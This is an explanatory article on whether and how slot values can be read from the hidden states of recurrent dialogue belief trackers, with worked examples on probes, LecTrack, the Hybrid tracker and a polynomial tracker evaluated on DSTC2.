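# Reading Slot Values from the Hidden States of Recurrent Dialogue Belief Trackers

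## Belief trackers, hidden states and what it means to read one

A dialogue belief tracker is the part of a conversational system that estimates what the user wants as the conversation goes on. For example, when a caller asks a restaurant-finding service for a cheap Thai meal, the tracker turns the caller's words into probabilities, and the rest of the system acts on them. Many trackers built since 2014 use a recurrent neural network, which stores its memory of the conversation as a list of numbers called the hidden state. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of those numbers. Whether people can still read the caller's wishes from them depends a good deal on which of at least four meanings of "read" they have in mind.

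### Slots, values and a caller who changes their mind

Belief trackers describe what a user wants using a fixed set of slots and values. A slot is a kind of constraint the user can set, such as food, area or price range, and a value is a choice for that slot, such as Thai, north or cheap. DSTC2, a widely used collection of calls about restaurants, comes from a 2014 contest for belief trackers. It has 91 values for food, five for area and three for price range (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014, *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*). A slot can also take the special value None, if the user has not yet set it, or Dontcare, if the user has no preference.

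Suppose a caller opens by asking for a cheap Thai restaurant. The system asks which part of town, and the caller says the north. Nothing fits, so the caller switches to Italian. There is nothing Italian in the north either, and the caller says that any part of town will do. The correct values after each turn are these:

| After the caller ... | Food | Price range | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks for cheap Thai food | Thai | cheap | None |
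| names the north | Thai | cheap | north |
| switches to Italian | Italian | cheap | north |
| accepts any area | Italian | cheap | Dontcare |

The table follows the DSTC2 rule that the correct value is the one the user asserted most recently. The belief state is a probability distribution over the possible values of each slot, given the dialogue so far. A perfect belief state would put probability 1 on each entry in the table. Real trackers also give some probability to other values, so after the third turn a decent one might give 0.85 to Italian, 0.10 to Thai and 0.05 to all other values combined.

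It makes sense for a tracker to spread probability over several values, because speech recognition is unreliable. In a sample call that Henderson and colleagues print, the caller says "The north uh area", and the software's top guess is a request for North African food. Callers also change their minds in about 40% of the DSTC2 dialogues, nearly always about food, partly because the organisers told them to look for an alternative when no restaurant matched. A dialogue system uses the belief state "to decide what to do next", as Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2015) write in *Multi-domain Dialog State Tracking using Recurrent Neural Networks*, so if the tracker still favours Thai after the caller has switched to another food, the system can recommend the wrong restaurant.

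### The hidden state

A recurrent network takes its input one piece at a time. Write x_t for the piece that arrives at step t (a single word in some trackers, a whole turn in others) and h_t for the hidden state afterwards. Then

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t), starting from h_0 = 0.

The function f is the same at every step, and training sets its weights. In the simplest version the network multiplies the old state by one matrix and the new input by another, adds the results, and squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a common refinement. It computes a candidate vector u_t in roughly that way and then blends it into the old state entry by entry:

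h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ u_t.

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the gate z_t is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The state keeps its old entry where the gate is near 0 and takes the new one where the gate is near 1. When the caller says "Italian", the network has to overwrite part of its state, and it then has to keep whatever represents Italian while the caller goes on to talk about the area.

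If h_t is a network's only memory, earlier words can affect later outputs only through it. The caller's fourth turn does not mention food. If the tracker still outputs Italian after that turn, the hidden state must hold Italian in some form, though the update rule does not specify which.

The early recurrent tracker in *Word-Based Dialog State Tracking with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Henderson, Thomson and Young, 2014) shows the contrast between a belief state and a hidden state within a single model. It carries two vectors from turn to turn. The first, p, is the belief state for a slot, with an entry for each value and a last entry for None. The second, m, is an internal memory, which the network updates by the rule m′ = σ(W_m0 f + W_m1 m), where f (here a vector, not the update function) holds features of the latest turn and σ squashes each entry into the range from 0 to 1. A reader can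 look up a value such as Thai in p, but m has no entry designated for it.

The difference comes from training. The designers decided in advance which entry of p stands for Thai, and training penalises the tracker whenever p disagrees with the human label. No label specifies what any entry of m should be; m only has to help the tracker predict later values of p correctly. Shuffling the entries of m, and the weights to match, would leave the tracker's outputs unchanged, so an entry's position in m means nothing by itself. An entry also doesn't have to encode exactly one fact. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, pointed out that looking at single cells misses information that a network spreads over several of them.

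### Probes

A readout is any function that maps a hidden state to a statement about slots. The output layer of a tracker trained on slot labels is a built-in readout. A probe is a readout that researchers add later, a small classifier or regression trained on frozen hidden states to predict some property. Hupkes and her co-authors call it a diagnostic classifier. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which the probes do not affect the model's training.

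Take a tracker with 100 numbers in its hidden state, and the food slot. The researcher runs the finished tracker over a few thousand annotated dialogues with its weights fixed. At the end of each turn the researcher saves h_t together with the correct food value, then sets some of the dialogues aside and fits a linear probe to the rest. In the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the probe is

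ŷ = softmax(W h_t + b).

W has one row of 100 weights for each food value. The score for Thai is the sum of the 100 entries of h_t, each multiplied by the matching weight in the Thai row, plus a constant from b. The softmax turns the scores for all the values into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the tracker unchanged.

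The probe is judged by its performance on held-out dialogues. The data should be split by dialogue rather than by turn, because neighbouring turns of one call have similar states and usually the same label. *Lost with a Map* (2026), a study of conversational state in language models, splits its data this way and freezes its readouts before evaluating them.

The score also needs a baseline. Zilka and Jurcicek (2015), in *Incremental LSTM-based Dialog State Tracker*, counted Dontcare as 25% of the correct food labels in the DSTC2 test data, so a probe that always predicted Dontcare would be right a quarter of the time. A powerful enough probe may also compute the slot value itself rather than read out a value the tracker has already computed, which is one reason researchers tend to start with linear probes.

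Why should a weighted sum recover anything from such a vector? One answer is an old proposal that Zhang and McCoy (2026) revive in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. It treats a hidden state as a sum of bound pairs, each joining a role to a filler. Slots and values fit the scheme neatly. After the caller's second turn the state would be roughly

Thai ⊗ food + cheap ⊗ price + north ⊗ area,

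where each word stands for a vector and ⊗ for the table of products of two vectors' entries. If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector that cancels every role except food, and multiplying by it returns Thai. That operation is linear, so a linear probe can learn it. Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They built artificial states from a linearly transformed version of this formula and put them in place of the real ones, and the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. Number sequences are much tidier than phone calls, of course.

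### Four senses of "readable"

The weakest sense of reading a slot value is that the value is decodable, meaning that some probe, of any kind, recovers it from the hidden state better than a stated baseline.

A stronger sense of decodable is that a linear readout is enough to recover the slot value. A state can be decodable by some function and still fail this test. Suppose the state has two entries, and the network stores Thai as either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and Italian as either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The product of the two entries is +1 for Thai and −1 for Italian, so it identifies the value perfectly. But a linear probe computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b. Its average score is b over the two Thai states and also over the two Italian states, so no choice of w₁, w₂ and b puts both Thai states above zero and both Italian ones below.

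Trained networks can learn codes of this sort. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. With 64 hidden units, the networks repeated 97% of sequences correctly, but a linear probe on the final state recovered 1% of the sequences and a small neural network 4%. The GRUs had encoded each symbol's position as a magnitude, something like x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃, so the first symbol dominates the sum until the network outputs and subtracts it. A probe that decoded and subtracted the symbols in the same order recovered 97%. With 1,024 units, a linear probe reached 99%.

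It is less clear how much this should worry anyone who probes a belief tracker. Csordás and colleagues say that the layered code suits reciting a list in order but cannot serve as a general store, and a tracker has to report the area without first reciting the food. Still, the result shows that a failed linear probe is poor evidence that the information is missing.

The next sense is stability, meaning that the same readout works at every point of the dialogue. A food probe fitted to states just after the caller says "Italian" might fail a turn later, when the conversation has moved on to the area, even if a new probe fitted there would succeed. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) found something close to this in an LSTM, a recurrent network with a second, gated memory called the cell state. Their LSTM predicted the next word of English sentences, and to choose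 between "suggest" and "suggests" its state had to carry whether the subject was singular or plural. They trained a separate probe at each step from subject to verb and tested it at every other step. Probes from the words in between transferred well among themselves, but those from the subject and the verb transferred badly. So the LSTM stored the subject's number in at least two forms, one around the subject and another for carrying it across the words that followed.

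In large language models, the shift can be a reversal. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a linear readout that separated factual from non-factual answers before any conversation. After a user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave a few inverted answers, the readout scored false answers as factual. They then refitted the readout to withstand the opposite-day prompt, but it still reversed during role-play about the model's own consciousness. This happened only for questions on that topic, and the readout remained reliable for basic science.

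In the last sense, the model uses the information the probe reads, so removing or altering it changes what the model does. After a caller switches from Thai to Italian food, the hidden state may still contain a trace of Thai, which a linear probe could recover perfectly even though the system searches for Italian restaurants. The reverse happens in the small GRUs, where the network depends on the whole layered code but a linear probe finds almost nothing.

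Testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on its hidden states. Giulianelli and colleagues paused their LSTM just after the subject, used the probe to predict whether the subject was singular or plural, and shifted the hidden and cell states slightly to bring that prediction closer to the correct answer. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, but the test had only 41 sentences, so the gain was three sentences. On 369 nonsense variants of the same sentences, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or about 18 more correct. This second result is better evidence that the LSTM was using the feature the probe had found.

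### Why anyone wants to read the state

The most practical reason is to find errors. Suppose the caller who switched to Italian is given the address of a Thai restaurant. The speech recogniser may have missed the word "Italian", or the network may have received it and failed to overwrite Thai. The final belief looks the same either way, but a probe applied after every word could distinguish the two. Giulianelli and colleagues were able to tell when a similar fault arose. In sentences where their LSTM chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any distracting noun appeared. *DeepSeer* (2023), a tool for explaining and debugging recurrent networks, is meant to serve the same purpose.

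People would also like to correct the errors they find. Being able to decode a value is not enough for this, because changing information that the model does not use has no effect. The LSTM experiment shows that a correction can work, but the researchers had to know the right answer to push the state towards it. A live system that already had the right answer would not need to correct the state.

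An operator who wants to trust a model on the basis of a probe needs even more. The readout must hold in conversations unlike the ones it was fitted on, and the model must act on the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes, and the readout that flipped mid-conversation illustrates why. People who call a learned tracker transparent, in any of the word's several senses, are usually asking for this kind of trust.

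## An LSTM tracker trained on slot labels: LecTrack (2015)

LecTrack, a belief tracker that Zilka and Jurcicek built at Charles University in Prague, is one of the easiest recurrent trackers to read, because it uses a linear readout, a single layer of weights, to turn its hidden state into a belief. Anyone who has those weights can calculate how much each entry of the state counts towards a value such as Thai or Italian at a given word. It is much harder to work out from them what belief the tracker will output ten words later.

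### From words to beliefs

LecTrack updates its belief after every word of a call. Most trackers of the time updated only at the end of a turn, so a system that relied on them could not respond to a caller in mid-sentence. LecTrack takes in both sides of the conversation as a single stream. The system's turns are written in a short code, in which a question about food becomes the three words "request", "slot" and "food". The caller's words are the speech recogniser's best guess, with a confidence score.

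Each word starts as a vector of 170 numbers, and the confidence score makes 171. A small network converts these into 300 numbers and passes them to an LSTM with 100 cells. The LSTM carries two vectors from word to word, the cell state c_t and the hidden state h_t. Žilka, in *Dialog Management with Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation proposal that describes an earlier LecTrack, gives the update as

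c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ x′_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t).

The LSTM computes a vector of new content, x′_t, from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f_t sets how much of each cell's old content remains, and the input gate i_t sets how much new content enters. Tanh squashes each cell's content into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the result appears in the hidden state. All three gates depend on the current word and the LSTM's state.

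A softmax layer then converts h_t into a probability for each value of one slot. Food, price range and area each have their own LSTM, and LecTrack multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of a complete request. So when a caller has asked for cheap Thai food in the north, the three values are in three separate hidden states. The earlier version used one LSTM for all the slots and had an extra non-linear layer before the softmax. Zilka and Jurcicek split the model because separate LSTMs trained faster and more reliably, and they do not mention readability as a reason.

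Training adjusts the LSTM and the output layer together to raise the probability of the correct value at the last word of each turn. This joint training makes LecTrack's state linearly readable, to the extent that it is.

### The output layer as a linear readout

Write w_v for the 100 weights that belong to value v, and b_v for its constant. The softmax gives v the probability

p_v = exp(w_v·h_t + b_v) / Σ_k exp(w_k·h_t + b_k),

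where the sum runs over all the slot's possible values. Dividing the probability of one value by that of another cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log(p_v / p_v′) = (w_v − w_v′)·h_t + (b_v − b_v′).

So the log-odds between any two values are a weighted sum of the entries of h_t plus a constant, as in a linear probe.

Take a toy area model with two entries in its hidden state and three possible answers. Let h = (2, −1), and let the weights be (1, 0) for north, (0, 1) for south and (0, 0) for None, with all the constants at zero. (A real LSTM's entries stay between −1 and 1, but the 2 makes the arithmetic easier.)

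| Value | Score w·h | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 2 | 7.39 | .84 |
| south | −1 | 0.37 | .04 |
| None | 0 | 1.00 | .11 |

The log-odds of north against south are (1, −1)·(2, −1) = 3, so north is about 20 times as probable as south. Raising the first entry of h by 0.5 would multiply those odds by 1.65, whatever the values of its other entries.

Only the differences between the values' weight vectors affect the probabilities, because adding the same vector to all of them would change every score equally. A large weight from an entry to Thai is therefore no sign that the entry stands for Thai, since its weights to Italian and every other food might be just as large.

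### What the output layer leaves unread

If a slot has K possible answers, the belief depends on at most K − 1 directions of the hidden state, because K − 1 differences between weight vectors determine all the others. Price range has three ordinary values plus Dontcare and None, so the limit is four directions out of 100. Changing the state along the other 96 doesn't affect the belief about price. The limit is six directions for area. For food it could be as high as 92, but it is lower in LecTrack, which replaces foods that appear fewer than 40 times in the training data with shared placeholders.

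The tracker needs some of this unread space to remember what the system asked. Suppose the system asks what kind of food the caller wants, and the caller says "I don't care". The food slot should change to Dontcare. If the system had asked about the area instead, the same answer should leave food at None. Just before the caller answers, the right belief about food is None in both cases, but the LSTM has to store which question the system asked. If the two beliefs are exactly equal, that information must lie either in directions of h_t that do not affect the output or in the cell state.

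The cell state does not enter the output layer, and it can hold information that the hidden state barely shows. This can happen when the output gate stays near zero for a few words, or when tanh flattens large values. For example, cells that contain 2 and 4 give nearly the same values after tanh, 0.96 and 0.999. If the forget gate then keeps 90% of the content at each word and nothing new comes in, ten words later the cells contain 0.70 and 1.39, and tanh gives 0.60 and 0.88. The two values are now easy to tell apart, although the ten words added nothing to either cell.

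This happens in trained networks, at least on artificial tasks. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) examines LSTMs that learned to recognise a run of a's followed by equally many b's, which requires counting. The hidden state reached its limits too early to keep the count, but the cell state had no such limit. Permanent hiding seems rarer. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) studied LSTMs that processed text character by character and found no cell that the output gate consistently blocked. Giulianelli and colleagues probed the upper layer of their LSTM for singular and plural. On sentences where the model chose the right verb, they got 90% from the hidden state and 91% from the cell state, so the cell state added almost nothing for this simple two-way fact. Whether a tracker's task is more like this or more like counting is an open question. Remembering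 "north" is a bit like remembering a plural, but a tracker that weighs repeated, uncertain mentions of Thai may need something closer to a count.

Most of the activity may even lie in directions that the output layer does not read. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks with linear readouts to produce rotating signals. They then tried to reconstruct each network's output from the two directions in which its state varied most. This worked almost perfectly for networks with small output weights (R² = .99) but failed for those with large ones (R² = .005), where a good reconstruction needed eight directions. The networks with large output weights produced their outputs from small changes in state, largely outside the directions of greatest variation. Zilka and Jurcicek do not report which kind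 of network LecTrack is, so a researcher who plotted only its main patterns of activity could miss the beliefs altogether.

An operator who sees the area model favour south can correct the current output by moving h_t along w_north − w_south until north scores higher. But the LSTM builds its next state largely from c_t, which this edit leaves unchanged, so south may well return at the next word. Giulianelli and colleagues changed both h_t and c_t when they intervened on their LSTM.

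### How well it tracked

Zilka and Jurcicek tested LecTrack on DSTC2. The scores below are goal accuracies, where a turn counts as correct only if the tracker has every slot of the goal right. The baseline is a simple tracker that the contest's organisers supplied, and the last row is for the tracker by Henderson and colleagues that updates once per turn.

| Tracker | Development set | Test set |
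|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | .61 | .72 |
| LecTrack, basic version | .63 | .62 |
| LecTrack, improved, one model per slot | .67 | .68 |
| LecTrack, improved, ten models averaged | .69 | .72 |
| Turn-based recurrent tracker | .70 | .77 |

The .72 score comes from averaging the predictions of ten models trained from different random starting weights. Each model has its own hidden state, and the average of their softmax outputs is not a linear readout of any one of those states. A single model, with one hidden state to read, scores .68, which is below the baseline.

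LecTrack did worse on its probabilities than on its top guesses. DSTC2 also scores the squared distance between a tracker's belief and the correct answer, from 0 for a perfect belief to 2 for complete certainty in a wrong value. The averaged LecTrack got .64, the baseline .46 and the turn-based tracker .35. A tracker that was right 72% of the time and always completely certain would have got .56. So it would be unwise to treat a LecTrack belief of .84 as an 84% chance, even though a reader can recover the probabilities exactly from the hidden states.

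LecTrack nearly matched its rival on the development set but fell behind on the test set. The organisers had collected the test calls with a different dialogue system, whose utterances were about 25% longer. Zilka and Jurcicek suggest that the extra words made LecTrack's predictions less stable, because it updates its state after each word. Turn-based trackers process a whole turn at once, so length affects them less. Zilka had said in an earlier proposal that long inputs did not hurt performance.

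A competing explanation is that LecTrack had not properly learned how a caller's answer depends on the system's question. Zilka and Jurcicek concluded this from its results on Dontcare, which it got right only 81% of the time, against 91% for the turn-based tracker. Dontcare made up 15% of the correct food labels in the development data and 25% in the test data. When the researchers took the Dontcare and None predictions from the turn-based tracker, LecTrack's goal accuracy rose from .72 to .75, which closed more than half of the gap. Both explanations can be true, because a longer system turn also gives the LSTM more chances to lose information about the question. Lengthening the system's turns in the development set by a quarter, and changing nothing else, would help to separate them.

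A later experiment from the same university supports the general idea of a mismatch. Plátek, Bělohlávek and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Dialogue State Tracking*, built a similar tracker that scored .89 on the development set and .73 on the test set. When they pooled all the DSTC2 calls and split them again at random, it scored .87 and .89. This shows that the new dialogue system caused the drop, but reshuffling evens out both utterance length and the share of Dontcare labels, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

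### Between the ends of turns

LecTrack produces a belief after every word, but DSTC2 has labels only for the end of each turn, so neither training nor testing covers the output layer's mid-turn beliefs. Zilka and Jurcicek knew of no public dataset for testing them, and Plátek and colleagues wrote the same a year later. It was therefore an assumption that the readout works word by word, and there is some reason to doubt it, because in the LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues studied, probes fitted at some words failed at others.

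Coman, Yoshino and colleagues came closer to a test in *An Incremental Turn-Taking Model For Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019). They rebuilt LecTrack with layers of the same sizes and measured its accuracy partway through the caller's utterances. Goal accuracy on the test set was .63 with the full utterance and .56 when they cut each utterance off at a fixed point, which left the first 68% on average. But they still compared the tracker's output with the label for the end of the turn. If a caller says "in the north, or actually anywhere", the label is Dontcare, and a tracker that reports north just after hearing "north" counts as wrong. They also trained the model against the final label at every word of the caller's turn, which rewards guessing how the sentence will end over reporting what the caller has said so far.

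In the same paper, Coman and colleagues trained something very like a probe, a second softmax layer on h_t that predicted whether the belief had settled, so that the system could start its reply early. Stopping when this layer was at least 85% confident gave a goal accuracy of .58, compared with .56 for the fixed cut-off. Accuracy in recognising what information the caller had requested, such as a phone number, rose more, from .86 to .91. So the hidden state probably carries some information about whether more is coming. However, the labels for "settled" came from the tracker's own accuracy, and a tracker can settle early on the wrong answer.

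LecTrack's goal accuracy rose from .63 to .82 when it was trained and tested on human transcripts instead of the speech recogniser's output, so better input removed about half of the errors. In many of the failed calls, the hidden state may have accurately recorded the recogniser's incorrect output.

A proper word-level test would need a label for every word. It would also need to measure how early the correct value appears and how often the tracker retracts it, two of the measures that *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (2025) discusses for systems that work word by word. Researchers probed a restaurant-booking model at every word in 2018, but it was a different kind of model.

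### Other slot classifiers on a recurrent state

Plátek and colleagues put classifiers for food, area and price range on top of a GRU with 100 units, and read its state at the end of each turn. They found that the network had to learn to carry values across turns. When they let training errors adjust the network only through the words of the latest turn, performance fell by more than 40%. They also replaced the three classifiers with a decoder that produces the slot values one after another, using attention to look back at the states for earlier words. Goal accuracy on the test set was .730 with the decoder and .727 with the classifiers. Because the decoder can look back at the state for the word "Thai", it relies less on the final state to contain that value, so two trackers with similar scores may store slot values in different hidden states.

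Sharing a state between slots made just as little difference in *Incremental Joint Modelling for Dialogue State Tracking* (Trinh, Ross and Kelleher, 2017), where a word-by-word tracker with a shared recurrent network scored .707 and separate trackers scored .702. Newer spoken trackers have moved away from recurrent networks with slot classifiers. *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs* (2025) connects a speech encoder to a language model, and its best version gets the full set of slots right 42% of the time on SpokenWOZ, a different collection of spoken dialogues.

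Liu and Lane (2017), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking*, used a single LSTM state for more than tracking slots. The LSTM has 200 units and updates once per turn. One classifier per slot predicts that slot's value from the state, and further classifiers use the state to choose the system's reply and pick a restaurant from the search results. The model got 73% of joint goals right on DSTC2. Each classifier is a small neural network with a hidden layer before the softmax, so the log-odds are no longer a weighted sum of the state's entries. The 73% accuracy shows that some function can decode the slot values from the state, but a linear probe might do worse.

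Liu and Lane say their design assumes that the LSTM's state "implicitly captures the complete state of the conversation". Feeding the model's previous slot predictions and replies back in as input made it less accurate, though they had expected an improvement. Joint goal accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.3% with the slot predictions, 74.8% with the replies and 72.7% with both (these runs used a different input setting from the 73% result). This is consistent with the state already holding the slot values, since feeding them in again would then add nothing. But extra inputs also make it easier to overfit a small dataset, which is the explanation Liu and Lane prefer.

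## Trackers whose recurrent state is a table of probabilities

A tracker can avoid an unlabelled hidden state if its network carries the belief itself from turn to turn. *Hybrid Dialog State Tracker* (Vodolán, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2015) describes a tracker that keeps a table of probabilities for each slot, with one row per value. A fixed rule updates the table after every turn, and an LSTM sets two numbers that control the rule. Vodolán and colleagues wanted to combine the accuracy of learned trackers with the "better interpretability" of rule-based ones, and they say that people can easily introspect the tracker's decisions. Their claim holds well for the table but much less well for the two numbers set by the LSTM.

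### How the table changes

The DSTC2 organisers supplied a separate language-understanding component that turns recognised speech into slot values with probabilities. The Hybrid tracker works from this component's output and does not receive the caller's words. If the system asks whether the caller wants Thai food and the caller says yes, a preprocessing step counts the answer as a mention of Thai.

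Write b_t(v) for the belief in value v after turn t, and i_t(v) for the probability that the caller has just mentioned v. The update rule is

b_t(v) = b_(t−1)(v) − b_(t−1)(v) Σ i_t(w) a(w, v) + i_t(v) Σ b_(t−1)(w) a(v, w),

where both sums run over every value w other than v. The coefficient a(v, w) is the rate at which probability moves from w to v. The first sum gives what v loses to values the caller has just mentioned, and the second gives what v gains if the caller has mentioned v. Since every loss is another value's gain, the table always adds up to 1.

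There are only two different rates. The rate c_new applies when probability moves from None to an actual value, as when a caller names a food for the first time, and c_override applies when it moves from one value to another.

Suppose the food table has None at .2 and Indian at .8. The caller says "Thai", and the language-understanding component gives Thai a probability of .7 and leaves the remaining .3 unassigned. Let c_new be .9 and c_override be .5. Thai gains .7 × (.2 × .9 + .8 × .5) = .406, with .126 coming from None and .28 from Indian. The last column repeats the calculation with c_override at .9.

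| Food | Before | After, c_override = .5 | After, c_override = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0 | .406 | .63 |
| Indian | .8 | .52 | .296 |
| None | .2 | .074 | .074 |

With the lower rate, the tracker still favours Indian after the caller has asked for Thai. An engineer can calculate that Thai would have overtaken Indian if c_override had exceeded about .60. Thai also overtakes Indian at the lower rate if the caller repeats "Thai" and nothing else changes, with Thai rising to .635 and Indian falling to .338.

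If the caller talks only about the price, every i_t(v) for food is 0 and the food table doesn't change. An LSTM has to learn to keep a value through turns like that, while the table keeps it automatically.

### Which moves does c_new control?

The equation that assigns the two rates does not match the text around it. According to the text, c_new controls the change "from hypothesis None to an instantiated slot value". But the equation sets a(v, w) to c_new when v is None, and v is the value that receives the probability. As printed, c_new controls changes to None, and c_override controls all other changes, including a caller's first mention of a food.

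In the example, the printed version moves probability from None to Thai at .5 instead of .9. This gives Thai .35, Indian .52 and None .13, and c_new has no effect.

The most likely explanation is that someone swapped two subscripts. However, the same condition and description reappear two years later in the follow-up paper, *Hybrid Dialog State Tracker with ASR Features* by Vodolán, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2017). The printed version could also work if the program gives the unassigned .3 to None. The printed version would then set how quickly the tracker forgets a value that the caller doesn't mention, and the example would end with Thai at .35, None at .346 and Indian at .304. In the 2017 tracker, the language-understanding component does produce a probability for None, the case where the caller mentioned no value.

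An engineer who finds c_new at .9 in a running tracker needs the program code to tell whether the tracker readily accepts a first mention or readily forgets.

### Testing the claim of easy introspection

Vodolán and colleagues argue that "the tracker's decisions can be easily introspected" because the rule uses only two learned parameters. The belief table is readable in all four senses: it needs no probe, its readout is trivially linear, a row means the same thing at every turn, and the rule uses the rows to compute the next belief. If an operator knows that the caller wants Thai food and sets that row to 1, the food table keeps the correction while the caller talks about the price. In LecTrack, the next word could erase an edit to the hidden state.

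The rule also limits the LSTM, because a value can gain probability only in proportion to i_t(v). The LSTM therefore cannot raise the probability of Italian in a turn where the language-understanding component reported only Thai. If that probability does rise, the engineer knows to check that component first.

The engineer can't easily find out why c_override was .5, because an LSTM with five cells and about 10,000 parameters sets it, together with c_new. The LSTM's inputs are the slot's name, 421 features for words in the system's actions, and the probabilities of the values the caller has just mentioned. The LSTM also carries its own hidden state from turn to turn, alongside the table. Two calls can therefore have identical food tables and identical new mentions of Thai and still end the turn with different beliefs. Vodolán and colleagues chose a recurrent network so that the rates could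 vary during a call, since new values are more likely to come up early, but they do not show what the five cells learned.

Another problem is that the two rates come from a linear layer, and the paper describes no constraint that keeps them between 0 and 1. If c_override were 1.5 in the example, the probability of Indian would end at −.04. Training presumably discourages such values, but a reader cannot assume that the rates stay within that range.

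The tracker that Vodolán and colleagues evaluated is also an average of 100 trackers. They trained some of them with settings that made the results depend heavily on the random starting weights, because averaging benefits from variety. The averaged table is still easy to read, but each turn now has 100 pairs of rates for each slot, and averaging those rates does not explain how the averaged table changes. Suppose two trackers receive "Thai" from the caller with certainty. The first is certain of Indian and has a c_override of 0, so it stays with Indian. The second has all its probability on None and both rates at 1, so it moves all of it to Thai. The averaged belief is then half Indian and half Thai, but applying the average c_override of .5 to the averaged table would reduce Indian to .25.

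### Accuracy with the same input

On the DSTC2 test set, the Hybrid tracker had a joint goal accuracy of .745. Vodolán and colleagues compare this with .737 for the recurrent tracker of Henderson and colleagues on the same input, but .737 is the score of the weaker of the two versions that Henderson and colleagues entered. Their fuller version, which can learn separate behaviour for each value, scored .742, only .003 below the Hybrid tracker.

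| Tracker | Input | Accuracy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | Slot values | .719 | .464 |
| Earlier rule-based tracker by Vodolán's group | Slot values | .737 | .429 |
| Henderson and colleagues, weaker version | Slot values | .737 | .406 |
| Henderson and colleagues, fuller version | Slot values | .742 | .387 |
| Hybrid tracker | Slot values | .745 | .433 |
| Henderson and colleagues, fuller version | Recognised words | .768 | .346 |

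By squared distance, where lower is better, the Hybrid tracker does worse than both versions from Henderson and colleagues and slightly worse than the rule-based tracker it was developed from. Accuracy rose by .008 when an LSTM replaced the hand-set parameters. Vodolán and colleagues also simplified the rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the LSTM's effect, but it suggests that the rules account for most of the tracker's accuracy.

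Some evidence suggests that the rules help when conditions change. The averaged version of LecTrack beat the Hybrid tracker on the development set (.69 to .657) but lost on the test calls (.72 to .745), which came from a different dialogue system. The two trackers had different inputs, so the rules may not fully explain the result.

Trackers that also used the speech recogniser's output did better, up to .784 for the best individual entry in the contest. In the 2017 follow-up, table-based trackers came close to this, with an average of ten scoring .780 when given the recogniser's output. But Vodolán and colleagues had to add more learned components around the table. They trained a language-understanding component together with the rest of the tracker, and they added a network that corrects the rate for each pair of values. Food has 93 possible values, counting None and Dontcare, so a single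 turn can have 8,556 rates instead of two. Removing the corrections raised the squared distance from .356 to .368. Vodolán and colleagues argue that rules help a tracker to generalise, and they make no claim about introspection.

One fault from that project shows the limits of a readable table. In the training calls, "asian food" was the recogniser's best guess 16 times, and 13 of those times it meant the value "asian oriental". An early version of the language-understanding component never learned this. A reader of the table would have seen the food row fail to change, but would have had to look at the component's training to find out why. Vodolán and colleagues fixed the fault by replacing one of the component's activation functions.

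### A polynomial in place of the rule

Another group went further and let training adjust the update rule itself. Sun, Xie and Yu (2015), in *Recurrent Polynomial Network for Dialogue State Tracking*, compute the new belief in each value as a polynomial. A small example from their paper is

b_t = 1 − (1 − b_(t−1))(1 − P) = b_(t−1) + P − P b_(t−1),

where P is the probability that the caller has just mentioned or confirmed the value. If the belief in Indian is .8 and the caller repeats "Indian" with probability .7, the new belief is 1 − .2 × .3 = .94.

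This simple version never lowers a belief, so it cannot handle a caller who changes from Indian to Thai. The full network also uses the probability that the caller rejected the value, the same two quantities summed over all the other values, and the constant 1. It multiplies its inputs in every group of three, with repeats allowed, which gives 56 products. Each product has a learned coefficient, and the weighted sum is the new belief. Beliefs above 1 could grow without limit over several turns, so a final function maps each one into the range from 0 to 1. The network treats each value separately and rescales the beliefs only when it outputs them.

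Sun and colleagues start training from a polynomial with 12 non-zero coefficients, which an earlier method had found by searching among rules that satisfy hand-written constraints. One constraint is that a mention of a value must never lower the belief in it. Training barely improved the polynomial's accuracy on DSTC2, from .755 to .756, but raised it from .627 to .648 on DSTC3, a later contest about tourist information. Starting from the polynomial instead of random weights mainly improved the probabilities. On DSTC2, networks that started from random weights averaged .753 accuracy, but their squared distance was .468 instead of .373.

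Sun and colleagues call their design "a kind of human interpretable computation networks". Each input has a plain meaning, and they report that only a few coefficients exceed 0.1 after training. A reader can start with those, although dozens of smaller terms might still matter together. Some of the coefficients are also hard to explain. For example, it is unclear what the weight on the product of the squared old belief and the probability of a rejection should be, or what it would mean if that weight doubled.

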